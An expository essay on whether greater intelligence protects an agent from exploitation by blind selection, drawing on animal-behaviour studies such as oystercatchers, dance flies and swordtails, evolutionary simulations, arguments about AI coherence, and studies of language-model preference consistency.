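# Whether greater intelligence protects an agent against exploitation by blind selection

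## What it means for blind selection to exploit an intelligent agent

Blind selection is a process that generates variants, keeps those that do well and repeats, without representing the agent it acts on or looking ahead. Natural selection is the most familiar example, and programmers run simpler versions of it on computers. Such a process can produce variants that benefit from the mistakes of an agent far more intelligent than anything in the process itself. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which then raise the cuckoo chicks. Whether more intelligence would protect the agent is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on how its terms are defined.

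*Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution* (Enquist, Arak and colleagues, 2002) takes an example from a 1951 book by the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. An oystercatcher, a wading bird, has three eggs and can incubate only one. One egg is the natural size for the species, but the bird prefers an oversized one. Ethologists call the oversized egg a supernormal stimulus because it draws a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved.

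On an ordinary beach, the bird's preference for larger eggs can do it very little harm, because a nest there normally holds only oystercatcher eggs. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of fish that live in empty snail shells, offers a general reason why such preferences evolve: in realistic conditions, the benefit of picking slightly exaggerated objects can outweigh the harm of picking ones that are too exaggerated. The bird avoids that harm where grossly oversized eggs never turn up.

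An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does, and a policy is fixed if it does not change while selection runs. The oystercatcher's preference for size is part of its policy. It is also a heuristic, a simple rule that works in familiar conditions and errs in some others. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, showed how simple such rules can be. According to the University of Groningen, he decorated about two hundred fake eggs and put them in place of real ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The gulls responded strongly to shape and size but little to spots and colour. When he laid a flat egg beside a nest, no gull tried to get it back in.

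Learned responses show the same bias. A pigeon trained to peck at light of one wavelength and to ignore light of a neighbouring one will often peck most at a wavelength it never saw in training, displaced from the rewarded light in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of research on mate choice, describes a further pattern in which responsiveness keeps rising as the signal grows, with no peak. So the oystercatcher's kind of error does not depend on instinct. Nor does the finding about its choice of egg depend on Tinbergen's own theory of instinct, which proposed a built-in motivational system that he likened to a hydraulic mechanism. He conceded much of the criticism of that model, as Beer (2020) recounts in *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*.

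### Exploitation without an exploiter

In Tinbergen's test, an oystercatcher mistakenly sat on a big egg that an ethologist had put there, but no lineage of big eggs became more common as a result. The test reveals an opening, meaning an input that an agent's policy responds to in a way that could benefit a variant, even if the agent has never met that input. Exploitation also requires variants and a way for the successful ones to multiply.

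Enquist and colleagues describe two species of dance fly (genus *Rhamphomyia*) in which males trade prey for copulations and prefer females with large abdomens. In one species, which biologists think resembles the ancestor, a large abdomen reliably indicates that a female's eggs are well developed. In the other, females can inflate their abdomens, so a female with undeveloped eggs can also obtain a meal. The male who feeds her almost certainly loses paternity, since she will usually mate several more times before she lays. This history is a reconstruction from two living species. The male is the target, the agent whose responses determine which variants do well. His heuristic is to prefer the larger abdomen. Each female with a slightly more inflatable abdomen is a trial, one variant tested against the target. The outcome is exploitation, a lasting gain to the selected variants that comes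 from the target's errors and leaves the target worse off by its own standards.

The females don't need to believe anything about males or want them to err. Enquist and colleagues explain how signals come to match a target's weaknesses. Selection acts only on the responses that a target actually gives. Its potential responses to appearances that nobody currently displays therefore drift, and at any time some of them are stronger than is good for the target. When a chance mutation produces an appearance that triggers one of these overly strong responses, the mutation spreads quickly, which biologists call sensory exploitation. The apparent cunning comes from the target's own responses, which determined which chance mutations spread.

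The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection, and lists the errors people make when they mistake the second for the first. They may suppose that the selected thing intends the outcome it reliably reaches, or expect it to cope with new circumstances as well as a planner would. They may also see no brain or computer large enough to have worked out the trick, and conclude that the trick cannot be very refined. An intelligent target could make this last error by looking at a dance fly, finding no intellect, and overlooking the many generations of trials that shaped its abdomen.

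Blind selection exploits an agent's error when the variants that profit from the error become more common because of it. Otherwise, the error is just bad luck. The shell-dwelling fish do not meet this test. When researchers offered them printed replicas with features up to three standard deviations above the average shell, the most common pattern was a preference for the most exaggerated, as in the oystercatcher. A fish that picks a bad shell has made a mistake, but the shells come from dead snails, so its choice cannot affect what later snails grow. An exaggerated signal is not enough to show exploitation either. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a playback experiment in which the calls of cuckoo chicks did not make barn swallows bring more food, and males brought less.

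A trait that spreads because of how an agent responds to it exploits the agent only if that response is also a mistake by the agent's own standards. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether natural selection will shape advanced AI, point out that one could say the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate dog breeders into copying them, through floppy ears and soft fur. They consider this description gratuitous, because the breeders' own preferences already explain the result. The definition above gives another reason not to call it exploitation. Spaniels multiplied because of how humans respond to them, but a breeder who wanted an appealing dog and got one has made no mistake by his own standards. If the dogs' appeal led him to keep animals that he would, on reflection, rather not have bred, the case would count as exploitation, even though the genes would still have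 no aims.

According to Enquist and colleagues, manipulation can evolve only if three conditions hold. The range of possible variants must be large, with new ones arising from time to time. The target must decide after observing what the other side does, since otherwise a signal could not affect the decision. And the two sides' interests must conflict. To illustrate the last condition, they compare the plain signs that transport authorities put up to direct traffic with the bigger, more ornate signs of shops and restaurants, whose ornament need not reflect anything about the goods. The same pressure towards display acts on shopkeepers, who have foresight, and on dance flies, which have none.

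Conflict varies in degree, which makes the harm from exploitation hard to measure. A fish that swims up to an anglerfish's lure would do best to ignore it. A parent should respond to its begging chicks, though perhaps less than they demand, and biologists have difficulty establishing the right amount. Enquist and colleagues conjecture that some manipulation is always likely in such partial conflicts within a species, though the departure from the best response may sometimes be small and hard to detect. It would be unwise to count every strong response to a strong signal as exploitation.

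### Three abilities that go under the name of intelligence

Whether a cleverer male dance fly would be safe depends on what he is cleverer at. He might have better accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the right response to the inputs that reach it. For example, he might see well enough to tell an abdomen full of eggs from one full of air. He might be capable of revision, which is a change the target makes to its own policy in response to losses or to reasoning. For example, he might learn from a few bad matings to distrust large abdomens. Or he might have foresight, which is choosing a policy by predicting how the selected population will respond to it. He would then work out, before any female had inflated her abdomen, that a preference for large abdomens will fill the population with females who merely look large, and he would choose by a cue that is harder to fake. No fly has this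 kind of foresight, and very few animals could.

Accuracy, revision and foresight do not always occur together. A chess program can play better than any human and still, if it always answers the same position with the same move, lose the same game twice to anyone who has found the winning line. The program is very accurate but does not revise its play. It also lacks foresight in the sense used here, because although it looks many moves ahead within a game, it does not predict which opponents its habits will encourage. A weak-eyed animal that never again touches a food that made it ill sees poorly but does revise its behavior.

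Accuracy includes both getting familiar cases right and applying what one knows to new ones. Enquist and colleagues count this generalisation as a kind of intelligence, since things that look alike often have causes in common, and they count individual learning as another. In their example, an animal that lives on berries comes across a new one. Generalisation gives it a first guess. If the guess is wrong, learning can correct it, after a period in which the animal eats something harmful or passes over good food. The first guess depends on accuracy and the correction depends on revision, so a claim that "intelligence" helped would be true of both but would not identify which one was responsible.

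Revision and foresight are also easy to confuse, because both may rest on reasoning. A person who reasons that a rule of thumb is wrong about the world as it stands, and drops it, is revising, even if no loss has yet occurred. Foresight means working out how the world will change because of the rule. A person can revise without foresight. For example, a reader who notices that sensational headlines disappoint may stop clicking on them without considering what headline writers will try once enough readers have done the same.

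An agent may also have an ability that it does not use. People can reason about their own habits, yet Boudry and Friederich mention addictions, superstitions, earworms and fads among the things that spread through a culture while subverting people's interests. They link this to copying without much conscious reflection, and say that the idea of "selfish" cultural units becomes less useful once people start to steer their traditions on purpose. On that account, people are protected when they actually revise their habits and traditions, and a high general level of intelligence does not guarantee that they will.

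### How blind a process can be

Selection can also be more or less blind. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich note that these conditions don't specify where the variation comes from or who or what does the selecting. Intelligence can play a part in either. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection by a breeder with a goal, unconscious selection by someone who simply keeps the animals he likes, and selection by nature. All three meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent selection matters more than intelligently produced variation, because intelligent selectors can steer evolution where they want even when the variation is random.

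The two entry points play different parts in exploitation. When the target does the selecting, its intelligence is what is being tested. However clever the target is, the process can still be blind, because what matters is whether the variants are made without foresight. For example, a breeder can use foresight to choose among puppies produced by a blind shuffling of genes.

Natural selection is at the blind end of the range, because its variants arise without regard to how the target will respond to them. Random search on a computer is nearly as blind. A program alters candidate solutions at random, scores them and copies the best. A person uses foresight in writing the scoring rule and deciding when to stop, but the alterations themselves are as uninformed as mutations.

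Gradient training, the usual way of fitting neural networks, is harder to classify. The procedure calculates which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers would improve the score, then moves all of them a little in that direction. *Optimisation* classes this as selection. A commenter on the essay objects that there is no pool of candidates, no competition and nothing to accept or reject. Another replies that gradient descent and natural selection both work locally, with little or no foresight, and that each step can be regarded as the winner among all the small steps available. The objection is right about the mechanism, and because calculating the local slope wastes fewer attempts than random trial and error, a count of trials will understate how fast the procedure searches. For the agent being exploited, though, what matters is that the ordinary procedure has no model of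 the agent whose responses produce that slope, so the reply is right on this point.

At the sighted end, an intelligent system proposes the variants and selection only sorts them. Boudry and Friederich's example is aircraft design, which relied partly on trial and error and partly on engineers who understood aerodynamics well enough to predict what a change would do. If the proposer also understands the target, the process gradually becomes deliberate manipulation and is no longer blind. Selection can even produce such a proposer by itself. *Optimisation* lists humans evolving to be good at lying as a mixed case, because natural selection produced liars who can predict what a listener will believe.

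### The two positions

The argument that greater intelligence protects an agent starts from the fact that exploitation harms the agent by its own standards, and so leaves evidence where the agent has reason to look. A more intelligent agent will make fewer errors and notice sooner when something is exploiting those that remain. It can also look for the general flaw that allowed the exploitation, and so fix many vulnerabilities at once. Blind selection has no foresight, so it can get around these corrections only when a new chance variation happens to work.

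A counterargument concerns unfamiliar inputs. An agent cannot store a tested response to everything it might perceive, so it must generalise, and Enquist and colleagues argue that generalisation "will always lack precision, independent of how intelligent the organism is". Any fixed policy therefore has openings. Blind selection can exploit them without understanding or looking for them, because given enough trials, one variant lands on an opening and is then copied. Greater accuracy may make the openings rarer, but the agent must still respond correctly to every variant to avoid being exploited.

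## The argument that smarter agents correct their exploitable errors

The argument that intelligence protects an agent from exploitation has three premises. The first is that an error others can exploit leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. The second is that a smarter agent can find any error in its own behaviour that a weaker one can predict. The third is that the smarter agent will correct such an error once it finds it, because the error deprives it of something it wants. If all three are true, a weaker process cannot keep exploiting a smarter agent.

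Much of this argument draws on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that it would be a good idea to run. He wanted to know what people can predict about a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Applying his ideas to natural selection, or to any other blind process, goes beyond how he used them.

### Efficiency relative to a predictor

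*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if the observer can never systematically predict the agent's mistakes. If the agent is epistemically efficient, the observer cannot predict the direction in which the agent's estimates will be wrong. If it is instrumentally efficient, the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's preferences better than the one the agent chooses.

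An efficient agent can still be ignorant. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if people had good reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are sometimes badly wrong, though nobody can reliably predict changes of 10% over the next month. Similarly, when a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should assume that he has missed something.

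A reader's comment on the article presents the idea as a short proof. Suppose a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own remaining errors better than humans do. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

Efficiency is a demanding standard. Another commenter points out that it roughly means being smarter than the observer in every way, whereas people usually worry about systems that are smarter in some ways. Yudkowsky himself knows of no instrumentally efficient agents outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe.

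Errors in share prices are also corrected differently from errors in a company's or an animal's behaviour. A trader who profits by buying an underpriced share also raises its price, which corrects the error. But as Arbital notes, a company can persist for years in a mistake that many investors recognise, and its share price may jump on the day it finally fires the chief executive. The mistake lasts because investors can't profit from correcting it. Likewise, a female dance fly who gets a meal from a male by inflating her abdomen does nothing to weaken his preference for large abdomens. Either he must correct the error himself, or selection must correct it in his descendants.

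### Money pumps and the pressure towards coherence

Yudkowsky gives his reason for expecting correction in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. He describes someone with circular preferences. She prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will always pay $50 for a taxi to the place she prefers. Starting in Berkeley, she takes three taxis, spends $150 and ends up back in Berkeley, perhaps ready to repeat the trip. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

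Her preferences are incoherent, meaning they break the rules of expected utility theory. In that theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights the numbers by probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Her preferences rank the three cities in a circle, which no set of numbers could do.

Yudkowsky expects any strong, general optimization process to remove this kind of behaviour. The traveller may notice that she is wasting money, or her programmers may notice if she is an AI system. A learning algorithm that rewarded saving money would change her behaviour even if nobody understood the problem. He concludes that people will not be able to predict any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimized agent, because if people can easily find an error, the agent can easily find and eliminate it too.

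Whether the $150 is a loss depends on what the traveller wants. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) jokes about an airline that thinks it has money-pumped a customer by selling him a flight to Paris and a flight back, when he simply wanted to visit Paris and come home. An outsider can explain any sequence of choices by supposing that the agent wanted exactly that sequence. Grace replies that the agent's actual preferences determine whether it has lost anything. If the traveller would rather have kept her money, she has a reason to change, even if her journey looks sensible to an outsider.

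### A process that predicts nothing

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient relative to people because it could use any reasoning they could. Blind selection involves no reasoning for an agent to copy. When a mutation gives a female dance fly a slightly more inflatable abdomen, nobody has predicted that it will fool males. An agent could therefore be efficient relative to every human being and still have an exploitable error that neither it nor any human had thought of. The commenter's proof does not rule out such an error, because it assumes that somebody can predict the error.

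Efficiency does not stop blind selection from finding an exploitable error, but it does limit how long the selected variants can benefit from it. Suppose a variant exploits an error, gains from it and leaves copies. An observer who has kept a record can now predict that the agent will make the same mistake when it meets the next copy. If the agent keeps making the mistake, it is no longer efficient relative to that observer. To stay efficient, it would have to notice the loss, connect it with the variant and change its response.

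This protection depends on the agent revising its policy. A very accurate agent with a fixed policy might be efficient relative to people when it first meets the variants, but lose that status once a variant has succeeded against it a few times. The agent must also be able to detect its losses. A male dance fly who feeds a female with undeveloped eggs has no way to learn that another male fathered her offspring.

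The agent might try to find its exploitable errors before selection does, by testing millions of random variants on a copy of itself. This could work if it had enough computing time and could generate the kinds of variant it will actually meet. Its safety would then come from a search at least as wide as selection's, which better reasoning about known errors could not replace.

A guarantee that covered strategies regardless of how they arose would avoid the difficulty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes such a guarantee for a logical inductor, a reasoning process whose probabilities serve as prices at which others can trade. The guarantee is that no strategy a computer can run reasonably quickly can exploit the inductor. It holds whether a mathematician devised the strategy or blind selection produced it.

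The premise that exploitable errors harm the agent also needs qualifying, because an error does no harm until a variant exploits it. Until then, an oystercatcher that looked for errors by tracking its losses would have had little reason to examine its preference for large eggs. Yudkowsky allows that an advanced agent might keep some incoherences that could never damage it. The bird's preference is different, because it is harmless only while grossly oversized eggs are absent. To tell the two kinds apart, an agent would have to work out which variants might appear.

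### Errors that stay in place

Even an agent that could find an error might not correct it. Yudkowsky discusses a powerful system that runs fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power, and whose builders prevent it from improving itself or creating other agents. He accepts that it could remain predictably incoherent. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes one that can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology while its makers continuously monitor it. Its intelligence would make it very accurate, but it could not revise its own policy.

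Yudkowsky thinks this case is possible but hard to bring about. According to Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, the process that produced the agent would have to apply little general optimization, and the agent would have to refrain from optimizing itself. He suggests the second condition would be harder to ensure. However, an agent can remain exploitable under weaker conditions, because a single error can survive a great deal of optimization if the process happens to overlook it and the agent has no reason to remove it. Yudkowsky mentions this loophole in his own argument.

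Correcting an error can also leave an agent worse off than the error would. Yudkowsky expects optimization to remove an incoherence only when this takes a reasonable amount of computation. A comment on *Agency and Coherence*, an essay about how selection favours consistent behaviour, compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with a rival that takes only 0.99 units but behaves incoherently on 1% of steps. The commenter calculates that the rival wins on average in tasks of up to 68 steps. The figure fits a race in which one error is enough to lose, since the rival's chance of completing 68 steps without an error is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, and its chance of completing 69 is just below half.

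The commenter adds that this calculation fails once some agent can exploit the errors. Such an agent would seek out the situations that produce them, so they would no longer occur on only 1% of steps. Blind selection can also make the errors more frequent, because variants that trigger them become more common and the target meets those variants more often. The errors can then outweigh the benefits of a shortcut that was previously worth using.

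Grace describes three ways incoherence might disappear: the agent reforms itself, its makers or the selection that produced it favour coherence, or coherent rivals outcompete it. She expects an agent to change where it or its creator can notice the incoherence, cares about it and can act on it. She is unsure how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. In one version, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with every chance of winning cut to a tenth.

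### Consistency and capability in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether more capable language models are more coherent. It asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences like the traveller's. The probability of a cycle fell sharply with model size, to below 1% in the largest models.

Later work partly supports this finding. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle, across 20 models that chose between items from a dataset called Quora. Some of the weaker models had a strong position bias, meaning they tended to choose an option because of where it appeared. When the researchers excluded the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On another dataset, GDPval, the same exclusion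 left no significant relationship. The researchers still prefer the unfiltered results because they think the cause of a cycle should not matter. That view is reasonable for exploitation, since a variant that lands in the favoured position gains from the bias whatever its origin.

A model can also have almost no preference cycles and still be easy to steer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it covers scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity (preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C). But when the options were nearly identical, a position bias appeared that was severe in some models. A seller whose product was no better than its competitors' could profit from this bias.

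*Incoherent Values?* (2026) is less favourable to the argument, because larger models did not consistently do better. The researchers varied the options themselves and checked whether a model that preferred A to B, and an improved A to the original, also preferred the improved A to B. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 58.6%. The smallest model in the family scored 58.2% with reasoning on, higher than either larger model with reasoning off. In these tests, reasoning before choosing seems to have mattered more than size.

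It also matters whether the remaining inconsistencies are random. A selected variant benefits little from random errors, because it may lose on the next occasion what it gained on the last, but patterned errors can sustain a lineage. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for such patterns and found significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. These results concern choices between described options, so they show errors that might be exploited, not actual exploitation. They still make it unwise to assume that greater capability has removed those errors.

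### Bales on the inference from sophistication to unexploitability

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines a larger argument, that an advanced AI system will act as if it maximises expected utility because otherwise others could exploit it. He calls an agent exploitable only if it would accept every trade in a series that guarantees it a loss. He denies both that sophistication would make an AI system immune to such trades and that every departure from expected utility theory would expose it to them. For example, an agent might always pay a penny to avoid a particular danger, however small the risk. This breaks one of the theory's rules, but nobody has shown how to turn it into a guaranteed loss.

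Bales first points to company boards, which face strong commercial pressure. Many of them still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose a board has three directors, and Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences may be consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Since boards continue to vote this way, Bales infers that circular preferences do little harm in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

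He then argues that immunity would bring fewer benefits than it seems to. To exploit an AI system's preferences, someone would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them and have the means to do so, such as access to a rare mineral if the preferences concerned one. The online discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* lists similar explanations for the lack of known cases. The conditions required may be too specific, the gain from each trade may be too small to bother with, or people may recognise the trick and refuse to trade.

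Bales's point about knowledge and desire applies only to deliberate exploiters, since blind selection needs neither. Bales notes that an agent can be exploited without an exploiter, if events happen to lead it through a bad sequence of choices. He thinks this possibility gives the agent reason to be immune only to sequences that are likely to arise naturally. But selection makes successful variants more common, which changes which sequences are likely, so an agent that prepared only for those likely at the start would be underprepared.

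Bales is more convincing when he says that immunity to money pumps would not prevent other kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters succeed by supplying false information, and investors by knowing more than the people they trade with. Neither needs a victim with circular preferences. A male dance fly that always prefers the larger of two abdomens has transitive preferences, but females with inflated abdomens can still obtain his prey. His mistake is about what a large abdomen indicates, and more coherent preferences would not correct it.

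Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort put into coherence could go into something else, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Deciding by the full rules of expected utility theory is computationally intractable if the agent represents the world in enough detail. An AI system might also have reasons not to make its successor coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a coherent successor must lack one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

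Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits. But he accepts the weaker claim that development will push advanced AI towards approximating an unexploitable agent, especially in situations it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right for familiar tricks, but it is less reassuring about a new variant, since a variant is rare until it begins to succeed.

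### Random traps and retained traps

One could still argue that a blind process is a minor danger compared with an intelligent opponent. *Agency and Coherence* supports this view with a thought experiment about replicators with randomly assigned reflexes. Some waste effort by changing their surroundings in circles. In an environment of "dumb matter", situations arise at random, so these replicators fall into traps only by chance. Once coherent agents evolve, they actively exploit the incoherent ones, which increases the pressure to become coherent.

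This contrast leaves out a population that adapts to the target without understanding it. Its variants arise at random, like the traps in dumb matter, but selection keeps the ones that work. In his essay on evolution, *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky notes that genes that help foxes catch rabbits leave more copies in the next generation. Genes don't have goals, but this process makes rabbits meet skilled hunters much more often than they would by chance alone.

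The exploiters don't have to be coherent in general, either. If one of the essay's replicators had a reflex that happened to collect what another wasted by going in circles, the first could multiply even if its other reflexes were inconsistent, as long as this gain outweighed the losses from the rest. Exploitation by selection can therefore begin before any coherent agent exists.

Selection can also build a trap in stages. Suppose a trap needs three features, and random changes produce each one once in a hundred trials. Chance would produce all three together about once in a million trials. But if each feature brings some gain as soon as it appears, selection can keep it while later variants add the others, and the whole trap takes about 300 trials, ignoring the time each feature needs to spread. An agent is therefore much safer if a partial trap gains nothing from its errors. A male dance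 fly lacks this protection if a female with even a slightly fuller abdomen attracts him a little more.

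## Why a fixed policy leaves openings that selection finds

A trap can evolve in stages only if the target already responds to the first stage. Enquist and colleagues attribute such responses to drift and trace how they arise in a small model, the Game of Presence. They built the model to show where game theory fails as a guide to behaviour. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and biologists often assume that evolution settles at one. The Game of Presence has a Nash equilibrium, but the players stay there only under very restrictive assumptions.

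### The Game of Presence

The game has two players, an actor and a reactor. The actor is either present or absent and makes no choices. The reactor decides how much effort, x, to make, and that effort is wasted if the actor is absent. In the researchers' example, the reactor is a female bird deciding how much to invest in breeding, and the actor is a male who may or may not be in the territory. The reactor is the target, and the actors are the variants that may come to exploit it.

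When the actor is present, it gains x and the reactor gains x − x². The reactor's payoff rises with effort at first, then falls because the loss from effort, x², eventually grows faster than the benefit, x. Its payoff peaks at x = 0.5, where the slope, 1 − 2x, is zero. At that effort, the actor receives 0.5 and the reactor 0.25. If the actor could draw an effort of 0.8, it would receive 0.8, which is 60% more, while the reactor would receive 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is 36% less.

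The imbalance is greater for smaller excesses. If the effort exceeds 0.5 by d, the actor gains d but the reactor loses only d². At an effort of 0.6, the actor's payoff is 20% higher and the reactor's is 4% lower. Selection therefore favours a slightly manipulative actor much more strongly than it favours a reactor that resists.

None of this matters if the reactor always knows whether the actor is there, because reactors that stray from 0.5 leave fewer descendants and selection brings the population back. But a real animal has to infer what is in front of it from light and sound, and an actor can take on many appearances. Enquist and colleagues therefore wrote a more realistic version in which actors can change their appearance by mutation and reactors have a separate response to each appearance.

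In their simulation, each of 100 actors has one appearance from a fixed set, and each of 100 reactors has a response between 0 and 1 to every appearance. In each generation, every actor meets every reactor. The program then draws 100 new actors and 100 new reactors from the old ones, with probability proportional to payoff, and mutates 1% of the new ones. A mutant actor takes a random appearance. A mutant reactor replaces its response to one randomly chosen appearance with a random number between 0 and 1. Neither kind of mutation depends on the other population, so selection is blind on both sides.

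Every run started at the equilibrium. All the actors had the same appearance, and all the reactors responded to every appearance, used or unused, with an effort of 0.5. The researchers ran ten simulations of 15,000 generations for each number of possible appearances and averaged the effort over the last 10,000 generations. With one possible appearance, the equilibrium held. With two or more, it broke down, and the average effort rose as the number of possible appearances grew. The most common appearance changed 0.004 to 0.014 times per generation, or roughly once every 70 to 250 generations.

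The actors did not need the most effective appearance, and typically used ones that were less effective than others in the set. In a further set of runs, producing half of the appearances reduced the actor's payoff by 0.1. These appearances still became common, although manipulation was somewhat weaker, because an appearance that draws an effort of 0.7 is worth more to an actor, even after the reduction, than an unpenalized one that draws 0.5.

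### Why unused responses drift

Suppose all the actors currently have appearance A. A reactor that responds too strongly to A loses something at every meeting, so selection keeps that response near 0.5. A reactor's response to appearance B, which no actor has, drifts because it doesn't affect how many offspring the reactor leaves.

Under the simulation's settings, with ten appearances, a new reactor has a one in a thousand chance of carrying a changed response to B. Mutations that don't affect reproduction replace one another in a population at the same rate as they arise in an individual, so the population's usual response to B will change about once in a thousand generations. The new value can be anything from 0 to 1. Once drift has scattered the unused responses, about half will be above 0.5, even though nothing has favoured overreaction.

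Suppose that the response to B has drifted to 0.8 and that a mutant actor has appearance B. The mutant earns 0.8 while the other actors earn 0.5, so it leaves about 1.6 times as many offspring. Unless its descendants die out early by chance, most actors will have appearance B after about ten generations. This is sensory exploitation, and it arose from a single random change.

Selection then starts to act on the reactors' response to B. Reactors that respond less strongly leave more offspring, so the population gradually becomes less sensitive to B. But this correction has to wait for a suitable mutation. With ten appearances, a mutation affecting the response to B arises among the 100 reactors only about once in ten generations, and two in five of these mutations would make a response of 0.8 worse or no better. Meanwhile, few actors still have appearance A, so the response to A is now free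 to drift along with the other unused ones, and new errors develop in these responses while the reactors correct their response to B.

A longer list of appearances harms the reactors in two ways. More of their responses are drifting, so the strongest unused response is likely to be stronger. Mutations are also spread over more responses, so a correction to any one of them takes longer to arise.

A mutant actor tries a random appearance in almost every generation, but reactors meet each such appearance too rarely for selection to correct errors in their unused responses. If one actor in 100 draws an effort of 0.8, a reactor with this error does 36% worse at one meeting in 100, so its total payoff falls by only 0.36%. In a population of 100, luck in who reproduces easily outweighs such a small difference. The error lowers a reactor's payoff enough for selection to correct it only when the appearance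 is already spreading.

Swordtail fish (genus *Xiphophorus*) may be a natural example. Males of some species have a long extension of the tail fin, the sword, and females prefer males with longer swords. *The enemies within* (Rice and Holland, 1997) reviews experiments by Alexandra Basolo on a related genus, *Priapella*, whose males have no swords. When she attached artificial swords to the males, the females also preferred longer ones. The preference therefore seems to have existed before swords did.

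Basolo also found that female preference rose almost three times as steeply with sword length in the swordless species, *Priapella olmeceae*, as in the sworded one. The model predicts this difference, because a strong response does females no harm until males start to exploit it. Pygmy swordtails show a similar pattern. Females prefer the larger males of another species to their own small males, but this preference is much weaker in a group of populations where the species' own males are large.

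This would be exploitation only if swords make females mate more often than is good for them, and Rice and Holland point out that nobody had yet established whether they do. Their information about the strength of the preference also came from a personal communication from Basolo. Comparing living species cannot show directly that a preference weakened after the sword evolved, because the species differ in other ways.

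If targets keep correcting their responses and variants keep getting around the corrections, the traits involved should evolve quickly. Rice and Holland give the example of lysin, a protein that abalone sperm use to bore through the coating around an egg. Faster boring helps a sperm beat its rivals, but it can also let several sperm into the same egg, which makes the embryo less likely to survive. Selection on eggs should therefore favour a coating that slows sperm down. The gene for lysin has evolved extremely rapidly, mostly in the part of the protein that touches the coating. The group that studied lysin preferred a different explanation, in which the coating changes to keep out pathogens and lysin evolves to match, and rapid evolution alone does not show which explanation is right.

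### Fixed policies and targets that generalise

Some fixed policies have no openings. The reactors in the simulation start with one, since they make an effort of 0.5 whatever they see. If the program had stopped them from mutating then, no actor could ever have gained by changing its appearance. The reactors lose this safe policy because selection does not preserve the parts of it they are not using.

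Responding identically to everything works in the simulation only because every reactor always faces an actor. A bird that made the same breeding effort whether she saw a suitable male, a male of another species or a bush would waste much of it. When the right response depends on the input, the target has to respond differently to different inputs, and it may misclassify an unfamiliar one.

In principle, a target could avoid this by storing a correct response to every possible input in a look-up table. Enquist and colleagues calculate that an animal with 1,000 sensory receptors, each either on or off, could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of stimulation, a number with more than 300 digits. They cite estimates that the human brain can store between 2³³ and 2⁵² bits. Even with unlimited memory, selection could never test so many entries, and the untested ones would be arbitrary.

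Game theorists have assumed that players ignore unfamiliar signals, respond to them as they would to the most similar familiar signal, or respond rationally even in situations that have never arisen. Experiments on animals, such as those on peak shift in pigeons, support none of these assumptions.

Enquist and colleagues replaced the look-up table with a small three-layer neural network to represent more realistically how animals respond to new inputs. Each adjustable number in a network affects its responses to many inputs, so selection on the responses in use also constrains the unused ones. Reactors with networks still made more effort than was good for them, but the excess was smaller than with look-up tables. The researchers suggest this was because the network tended not to produce the same response to very different inputs, and because all its responses passed through a common output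 stage, which made it difficult for any input to produce an effort far from the optimum. In this comparison, generalisation gave some protection, although networks with more receptors were on average easier to manipulate.

The researchers also used the network to test what happens when one side stops evolving. They first let actors and reactors evolve together for 150,000 generations, during which some manipulation persisted. They then continued the simulation for another 150,000 generations in two versions. The actors became better at manipulating the reactors when only the actors evolved, while the reactors' effort settled at the optimum when only the reactors evolved. When the researchers finally let both sides evolve again, manipulation continued.

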